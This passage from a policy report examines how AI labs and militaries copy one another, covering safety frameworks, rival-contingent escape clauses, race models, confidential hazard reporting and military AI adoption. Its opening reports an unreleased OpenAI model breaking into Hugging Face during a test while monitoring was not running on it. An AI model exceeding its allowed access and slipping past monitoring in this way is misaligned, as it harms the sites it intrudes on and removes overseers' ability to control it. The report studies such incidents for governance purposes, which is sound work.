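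The most serious known failure came in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI had monitoring software that might have caught this. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A lab that applies strict safeguards only to models it considers dangerous can misjudge a model and leave it without them even if everyone follows the rules, so this may not be a case of decoupling.

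Constantin reports that OpenAI then paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and made the monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring required about 20% extra computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the break-in and early signs that the company's coming Astra model might reach the top hacking threshold in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. A policy that was only for show would probably not have led to these measures, although the embarrassment of the break-in may have mattered as much as the policy did.

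Staffing could also reveal decoupling. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its framework, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Clauses tied to rivals

Labs have also made their frameworks' requirements depend on what rivals do. In the best-known example, OpenAI added a passage in April 2025 that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the passage drew criticism.

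OpenAI was not the first to do this.

| Version | What the developer wrote about others |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
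| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | When it judges the risk of a release, it may take into account that similar public models have weaker safeguards |

Labs may have copied the escape clause from one another, as they did the rest of the framework, or written it independently under the same competitive pressure.

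The labs argue that one developer's restraint achieves little if others carry on. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if a careful lab paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI made a similar argument in a late 2026 post calling for shared safety thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal did not specify where the first threshold would be or how a lab could pass it.

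The argument is sound for a single decision but causes trouble when every lab uses it. Suppose three labs' filters stop 99%, 95% and 50% of dangerous requests. Attackers will use the third lab's model, so the first two can relax their filters to 60% without adding much danger. They would still be more protective than the third, as OpenAI's clause requires. If the third lab then improves its filter to 90%, attackers will move to one of the other two. The improvement achieves little unless the first two labs also restore their filters, which OpenAI did not promise to do.

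Unusually for an AI company, Anthropic promises in its current policy to copy its rivals' safety measures under certain conditions. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own work until it can. If any single rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay its work to do so.

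The first of these promises will seldom apply, because it depends on every such competitor providing the evidence. If there were four and each had an independent 70% chance of doing so, all four would provide it only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it may pause in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

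Critics objected most to the loss of the old pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on in making important decisions. For example, someone who took a job there because of the pause commitment would have reason to feel misled. Anthropic's defenders can reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had mentioned other developers' conduct as a possible reason. Even so, a promise to stop is most valuable when a company would lose a lot by stopping, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop in that situation.

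Anthropic's two arguments are also in tension. It credits its 2023 policy with persuading rivals to follow, but it now assumes they would not follow if it paused. Both could be true, because publishing a framework demands much less of a company than pausing does. In that case, setting an example works mainly for the safeguards that are easiest to adopt.

### Mythos Preview and trusted access

Labs have also converged on restricted release, in which a developer gives only approved users access to a dangerous model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its release of Mythos Preview to trusted organisations, and warned that the model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Soon afterwards OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme, which gives approved users hacking abilities that the company restricts for everyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,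 meanwhile dismissed Anthropic's announcement as "fear-based marketing".

OpenAI's programme had been running since February, two months before Anthropic's Glasswing, so one could argue that either lab copied the other. Public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule, as Haotian Ding notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a theoretical paper on how a lab's warnings can prompt a rival to speed up.

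The timing has several other possible explanations. Both labs' models were getting better at hacking in the same months, so both faced the same danger. OpenAI may have planned the expansion long before April. Both labs could also have borrowed the idea from computer security, where researchers commonly give a software maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it. OpenAI had also restricted a model before, withholding the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 for fear of misuse.

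Showing that OpenAI copied Glasswing would require evidence that it acted differently because of Glasswing. Internal messages or a changed release plan would be the best evidence. A distinctive detail that appeared first in Anthropic's programme and then in OpenAI's would also help. Z.ai's two-week trial of GLM-5.3 with security partners came later and resembled Glasswing more closely, but it too could have come from ordinary security practice.

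### Imitation or law?

A lab that publishes a safety framework today may simply be obeying the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act.

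Dates help separate the two causes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their frameworks before the California law or the European code existed, though they may have hoped to influence future rules. Anthropic and GovAI write that the voluntary frameworks helped shape these laws. In effect, governments copied the labs' idea and made it compulsory for the labs that had not adopted it.

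The wording provides better clues. OpenAI says it designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in California's law. Its four risk categories are the same as the European code's: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

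Harmful manipulation is the most revealing of the four. In April 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. A year later, OpenAI returned to the subject in the document it wrote for regulators, although it calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind had added a manipulation threshold in September 2025, so OpenAI could have been following a rival, but the law is the simpler explanation.

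Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate document for regulators, so an outsider can set aside the legal requirements and see what remains in their voluntary policies. In Anthropic's case, that includes a promise to match a rival's better safeguards. This method works less well for Google, which doesn't appear to have a separate document for regulators.

The law could also reduce decoupling, because a developer in California can now be fined for ignoring its own framework. But it also gives developers a reason to promise less. For example, a company that promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate" will rarely break that promise.

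## How watching a rival changes speed and caution

A lab that fully follows its safety framework still has to decide how fast to move, and that decision depends partly on what it knows about its rivals. Boeing, for example, rushed into the 737 MAX after hearing about a large Airbus order. In some models of technology races, better information about rivals makes such decisions hastier.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

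*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

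Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between them, so if enmity is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can overtake it only by dropping its own below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.3, so the laggard has no reason to try to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard could gain by overtaking it. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and a leader with a very small lead takes hardly any precautions.

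If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a capable team can assume that it is probably ahead, so it can be careful. A weak team takes big risks, but it wins only if the other team is weak too. A team that doesn't know even its own capability has the least reason to neglect safety, since it can't tell whether doing so would change the result.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

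| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With a maximum of 4, differences in capability usually matter more than cutting corners, so the race is safer. But the danger nearly triples if the teams know about each other. In the last row, where enmity is milder and the maximum is low, sharing information makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception, but they still summarize their results as showing that information increases the danger, which is too broad.

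### When luck matters

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their version, a state whose score is higher than its rival's by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20.

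Races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that a slight advantage determines the winner, because a small cut in safety can then greatly raise the chance of winning. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities made the race safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. Two states that know they are equally capable are strongly tempted to cut corners in a decisive race. A larger role for luck removes much of this temptation, so they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly to changes in the role of luck.

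The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether a small lead decides the race. As that lead becomes more decisive, the second model turns into the first. Enmity also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, when competitors are only moderately adversarial, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

Being first in AI has not seemed to give a lab much lasting advantage so far, since rivals have matched many leading models within months and the lab in second place still finds customers. But if a lab's managers think the first company to build some future system will gain a permanent advantage, they will act on that belief, and learning that a rival is close could make them less careful.

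Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. If fear of being behind had been the main cause of the buildup, the discovery should have slowed it.

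The atomic bomb is a better example. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### When rivals can respond

In both models, each side chooses its level of safety once, but real labs can watch each other and change course. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when firms interested only in profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

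In one model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If they keep pace with safety research instead, their profits grow by 10% a year without any risk. Both firms are then better off holding back if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above 10%.

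Even if two firms would both be better off holding back, each might do better still by racing while the other waits. The prospect that the other firm will notice and start racing too can deter this. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, because a firm that starts racing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

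Openness helps in this model, whereas in Armstrong's it usually does harm. If teams choose only once, they can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to judge how much they could gain by cutting corners. If they keep choosing, they can also make their own restraint depend on their rival's. AI labs keep choosing, which favours openness, but only if the danger is large enough. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms in this model race even though they can see everything.

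### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave when they can watch a rival. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices and positions. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

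Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round. If both players chose Unsafe, they got 2 units each, and if both chose Safe, they got 1 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

A winner who had made Unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum was 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind did not face this risk.

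An earlier model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) suggests what to expect in short races for a very large prize. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, everyone does better if all developers work safely once the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. But unsafe developers still outcompete safe ones until the risk reaches about 78%, so between those two figures competition leaves everyone worse off. The experiment's 60% treatment falls in this range, although the experiment's rules differed slightly from the model's.

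Fernández Domingos and Han found support for neither of their preregistered hypotheses. They predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both cases. They also predicted that players' appetite for risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would affect their choices, but found no significant effect. After seeing how these players behaved, they added the 10% treatment, in which players chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time.

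The prize may help explain why the difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90% mattered so little, because it makes one risky move against a cautious rival very profitable in either treatment. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and can expect about 103 units if the maximum risk is 60%, or about 99 if it is 90%.

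Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people, so the findings behind the paper's title are exploratory. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient was 0.607, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were e^0.607 ≈ 1.8 times as high. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

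Players also chose Unsafe more often when they had fallen behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from rounds after both players had chosen Safe, and it is only just significant (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is that those who were ahead chose it more often.

The effect of the opponent's move is also less certain than it looks. Two players who both like the Unsafe option will seem to be responding to each other even if neither is paying attention to the other. The preregistered type of regression allows for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

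The players in every pair could see each other's moves, so the experiment can't show that watching a rival made people less careful. A useful follow-up would hide the opponent's moves from some pairs.

AI models are a poor substitute for human players in such a test. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and found no common strategy among them. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate its payoffs.

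### A rumour about a proof

Real labs rarely explain why they sped up, but OpenAI did in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's AI system proved that the equations can break down.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that others had solved two of the Millennium problems, and it started its own effort the same day. At first it worked on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. After its AI agents solved a problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to the related Navier–Stokes problem. The agents had a proof on 5 September,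 about 88 hours after the first ones started.

The rumour was partly wrong. It concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. OpenAI believed they had solved Navier–Stokes, and after finishing its own proof it contacted them to offer a joint announcement. It then learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem instead. OpenAI had raced in response to a result its rivals did not have, much as the United States had done over missiles the Soviet Union did not have.

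OpenAI had another reason to start, because it had been training a much stronger model since 28 August and would probably have tried it on famous problems before long. The rumour clearly affected the timing, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that the company would not have tried the problem otherwise.

Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that word of the pair's method, and not just of their success, had reached OpenAI before it set its model to work. If he is right, OpenAI was copying as well as racing. OpenAI denies seeing any of the pair's work before they published it, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely use AI labs' tools for unpublished work.

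The episode is good evidence that news of a rival's progress can change a lab's plans within a day, but it provides little evidence about safety. It doesn't show that OpenAI became less careful, and OpenAI says it kept the same monitoring and isolation as in its other tests of frontier models.

### Warnings that reveal progress

Haotian Ding (not the Jeffrey Ding who studied locks on nuclear weapons) cites the Navier–Stokes effort as an example of how labs respond to signs of progress. He models a lab that has found a dangerous ability in its own AI. If the lab warns the public, defenders can prepare, but a rival may take the warning as a sign of a breakthrough and speed up. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview put the company in roughly this position.

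Suppose that 60% of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced, meaning they have a lead that a rival could still close. The rival can't see which labs are advanced, and speeding up is worthwhile only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the lab it faces is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 2 and any other lab loses 1. Issuing a warning is worth 1.4 to the lab, counting its own safety and outside rewards such as good publicity. The lab also loses between 0 and 4 by preparing the warning, with every amount in that range equally likely.

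If the rival never responded to warnings, every lab whose costs were below 1.4 would issue one. The rival would then think 60% of the warnings came from advanced labs and would speed up. But if it always sped up, advanced labs would stay silent, because they would lose more than a warning was worth. All warnings would then come from the other labs, so the rival would have no reason to respond.

The outcome has to lie between these extremes. Ding's formula gives a threshold of

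*b*† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 2.8,

and the rival speeds up after 1.4 / 2.8 = 50% of warnings. Advanced labs then report if their costs are below 1.4 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.4, which is true of 10% of them. The others report if their costs are below 0.9, which is true of 22.5%. For every 100 dangerous findings, the rival sees six warnings from advanced labs and nine from others. It therefore thinks that there is a 40% chance that a warning came from an advanced lab, which is exactly the point at which it doesn't mind whether it speeds up or not.

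A government that wants more warnings could pay for them, with a subsidy of 0.56, for example. It could instead let labs report confidentially to a body that alerts defenders without the rival finding out. The table assumes that a confidential report is worth slightly less to a lab than a public one (1.2 instead of 1.4) because it reaches fewer defenders.

| | Public warnings only | With a subsidy of 0.56 | With a confidential channel |
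|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a finding | 10% | 14% | 30%, about half of them in confidence |
| Other labs that report a finding | 22.5% | 31.5% | 32.5%, all in public |
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| Rival's estimate that a public warning came from an advanced lab | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Findings reported, out of 100 | 15 | 21 | 31 |
| Times the rival speeds up, per 100 findings | 7.5 | 14.7 | 2.2 |

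The subsidy brings in more warnings but nearly doubles the number of times the rival speeds up. The mix of labs issuing public warnings stays the same, so someone who studied only those warnings would miss the increase in speed-ups. The confidential channel does better on both counts. It lets advanced labs avoid being chased by giving up 0.2, so they would all report in confidence if the rival sped up after more than 10% of public warnings. Only the other labs would then warn publicly, and their warnings would not be worth the rival's response.

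Whether warnings make the world safer depends on how much the defenders' preparations help. In Ding's example, the preparations cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. A public warning therefore lowers the risk as long as the rival speeds up less than 75% of the time. With the numbers above, each warning lowers the risk by 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 point without the subsidy and by 0.2 points with it. The subsidy produces 21 warnings instead of 15, but together they prevent less than a third as many accidents.

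Ding also proves that if a lab's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of accident, voluntary warnings always reduce the total risk. Warning uses the lab's resources and the rival's response hurts the lab, so the lab won't warn unless doing so makes an accident less likely overall. This argument assumes that the lab cares about the same accident as everyone else, so it fails if the warning protects the lab's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people. It also fails if the lab wants publicity, which is hard to rule out for a company that sells AI. A small subsidy can still be useful when the lab has little to lose from an accident, because it would otherwise warn too rarely.

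Nobody has tested this model on real warnings. It also leaves out that labs often advertise their progress directly, as Anthropic did when it published Mythos Preview's benchmark results alongside the warning. A confidential channel would do little to slow a rival that could read about the same AI's abilities in a press release.

### Reporting hazards in confidence

Aviation has long had such a channel. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA collects confidential safety incident reports for the Federal Aviation Administration. Some aviation reporting systems also grant limited immunity, so people can report problems without fear of punishment. The incomplete log entry before the Lion Air crash shows why such reports matter.

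*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed something similar for AI. A clearinghouse would receive evidence of dangerous abilities from developers and others, and pass the important reports to people who could prepare defences. Some reporting could be compulsory, which would make it harder for advanced labs to stay silent.

Labs' promises to share such information are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks because its policy said only that it would "aim to" share information with governments about models that posed a serious risk. Labs also face legal obstacles. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a centre where AI companies could exchange reports, but notes that they may worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, and about being sued over what they disclose. It recommends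 rules to protect companies that report in good faith.

A reporting system should also cover near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses this as one of six criteria for judging how well countries handle AI incidents. Near misses are especially suited to confidential reporting, because a lab that admits to one in public may damage its reputation and reveal what its newest model can do. But reporting an incident does not prevent it, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, and reporting helps only if somebody uses the report to limit the harm or fix the cause.

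Secrecy about hazards also has a drawback that Ding's model leaves out. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, labs can hold back together only when each can see how far the others have got. One way to combine secrecy with this visibility would be to keep the details of a hazard confidential while telling all the labs roughly how capable each other's unreleased models are. That would make restraint easier to check, but a lab would also learn when a rival was close behind, and in Armstrong's model this knowledge leads teams to take fewer safety precautions.

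## How states copy one another's military AI

The United States reveals a good deal about its military AI. Officials announce strategies in speeches and publish research plans, partly because they need money from Congress. Chinese officers and engineers read this material closely, and some urge their own forces to follow it. The United States also copies its rivals. Its military has used in combat a drone modelled on an Iranian one, and American strategists want their forces to adopt AI as fast as they believe China is adopting it.

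### What Chinese military writers see

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. They are the articles in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers are officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined.

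The articles treat the United States as both a rival and a model. They describe China's military AI as lagging, and some writers also put China behind Israel and Russia in practical use. Meanwhile, a popular story in Washington was that China had already won the AI race, and a former Pentagon software chief said so publicly in 2021.

The sample contains only public articles, so it leaves out secret assessments and doesn't represent the Chinese military's official position. Selecting by title favours writers who are enthusiastic about military AI and misses an article whose title mentions only "drones". The study doesn't compare AI with other subjects. Chinese articles about aircraft carriers or submarines might mention the United States just as often, since it has the world's strongest armed forces.

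### From a speech to a national plan

The earliest of the 140 articles, from 1988, described American computer systems for military decisions and called for "some sense of urgency". Few others followed until 2015.

In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, introduced what became the Third Offset Strategy. The name refers to two earlier attempts to offset larger enemy forces with better technology, first with nuclear weapons and later with precision weapons and stealth. Many Chinese strategists concluded that the United States would now use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia.

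In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The most cited of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo worked and what it might mean for military command. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that China should not be impatient but could not sit idle either. He wrote that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because a war might not leave it enough time.

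That October the White House published two reports, one on preparing for AI and one on research priorities. Many Chinese strategists took them as a sign that the United States was about to make AI a national strategy. In July 2017 China published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030 and included military uses such as support for command decisions. *The US Factor* concludes that China "swiftly emulated" the American approach, and cites analysts who found close similarities between the documents in both their main goals and their detailed recommendations.

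The similarities are better evidence of copying than the order of events, because China had AI initiatives before 2016 and might have written a national plan anyway. If Chinese officials copied the reports, they copied a plan that the United States was slow to carry out. The Obama administration left office three months after publishing the reports, and the Trump administration did not launch a national AI initiative until February 2019.

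Chinese writers also made the American effort look more unified than it was. According to an article the study quotes as typical, the US military proposed the Third Offset in 2016 and released the national research plan along with a roadmap for unmanned systems. In fact, Hagel had spoken about the Third Offset in 2014, the White House issued the research plan, and the roadmap covered the years from 2009 onward.

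A few writers urged caution, but the great majority of the articles called for urgent action. In 2022 Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned against reforming the armed forces based on a vague understanding of AI and an overactive imagination. They thought hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" and set back modernisation. Their concern is close to what this report calls misadoption.

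### Contracts and wars since 2022

Purchases are better evidence than articles of what China's armed forces want. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model*, state-owned companies and defence research institutes are still the core suppliers, but many smaller, less traditional companies also win contracts.

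The institute, an American think tank, sees this as part of a system that moves civilian technology into the armed forces on a large scale. The notices show that China is buying AI from many sources, but a contract award doesn't show that the product worked or that any unit learned to use it. Russia's experience with electricity before 1914 shows how large the gap between acquiring a technology and using it can be.

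The 140 articles stop in 2022, so they contain little about Ukraine and nothing about the American and Israeli war with Iran. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites reports that China is training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", apparently in response to armies that rely on AI. The soldiers learn to corrupt an enemy's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and attack its data centres and networks. That would be a way to counter American AI without copying it.

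Outside observers could easily draw the wrong lesson about AI from the war with Iran. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, with help from Maven, a system that analyses images and other intelligence to find targets. An American intelligence official said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Steckler points out that the strikes did not bring strategic success, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI wins wars. It would be just as wrong to conclude that the system was useless, because faster targeting can't make up for a poor strategy.

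### An American copy of an Iranian drone

Iran's Shahed is a cheap drone that flies to a target and explodes. Russia has used large numbers of them against Ukraine, and Iran and its allies have used them in the Middle East. The American company SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as fifteen employees, reverse-engineered the Shahed to make LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System. The company received a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later.

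This is a clearer case of emulation than China's 2017 plan, since the Americans had a particular weapon to copy. They also had much better evidence that the original worked, from years of attacks. The Shahed also suits copying because it is simple and because a force that plans to lose its drones doesn't need each one to be excellent.

But a cheap design can still be expensive to produce. The United States restricts Chinese parts in its weapons, and one drone manufacturer told Steckler that this makes components "literally 100 times more expensive". American factory workers also earn about ten times as much as Ukrainian ones. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones of all kinds a day, and it isn't clear how many LUCAS drones SpektreWorks could make.

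An earlier American attempt at cheap mass production went worse. The Replicator programme, launched in 2023, was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Replicator also came without new doctrine or changes to the units that received the drones, so those units had little guidance on how to use them.

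### Copying a rival's speed

Many American strategists care less about any particular Chinese weapon than about how quickly China puts new technology into service. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that the United States has to compete with China on scale but should not copy its political system. It praises the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which named seven leading projects and gave every military department and command 30 days to propose at least three follow-on projects of its own. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law.

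In June President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

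Orders like these can speed up equipment purchases but can't make units use the equipment well. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at GovAI, builds on Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity and describes eight barriers to adoption. He focuses on autonomous drones, which he considers one of the hardest cases.

| Barrier | Example from the US military |
|---|---|
| Technical limits | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions |
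| Culture | In 2016 the head of the Army's aviation centre argued that too many drones would take away from crewed aircraft |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts, which slowed it down |
| Politics | Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones |
| Industry | Shipbuilders compete with AI data centres for the same engines |
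| Testing | The Fire Scout, a drone helicopter, first flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019 |
| Integration | During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship captain delayed an AI update, unsure about using it in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire |

He expects a total war with a country like China to weaken most of these barriers. But he warns that starting only once the war begins might be too late, since new factories, training and doctrine take time.

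### Successes on paper

Steckler took part in a programme that would have misled any foreign army that read about it. In Iraq in 2006, the US Army paired Apache helicopters with drones, and the commander reported that the mission success rate rose from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014, the Army tried to build on this by putting Apaches and Shadow drones in the same units. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather the Apache could handle. Helicopter crews were already too busy to manage it, and some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war.

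The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing the end of the programme, it was still publishing papers that praised the pairing. A Chinese analyst who relied on those papers could have recommended copying something that American units had stopped using.

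In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), Herbert Lin explains why such reports are common. The people who run a weapons programme have to protect its budget, so they have little reason to be frank about its problems. Many also sincerely believe in the programme, and people tend to accept welcome evidence on much weaker grounds than unwelcome evidence. The American military's can-do culture makes doubts still harder to express.

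The rail gun fires projectiles with magnetic fields instead of explosives. Officials and contractors called it a revolution in naval warfare. The US Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years and cancelled it in 2021. Its barrels wore out quickly, and ships couldn't supply enough power.

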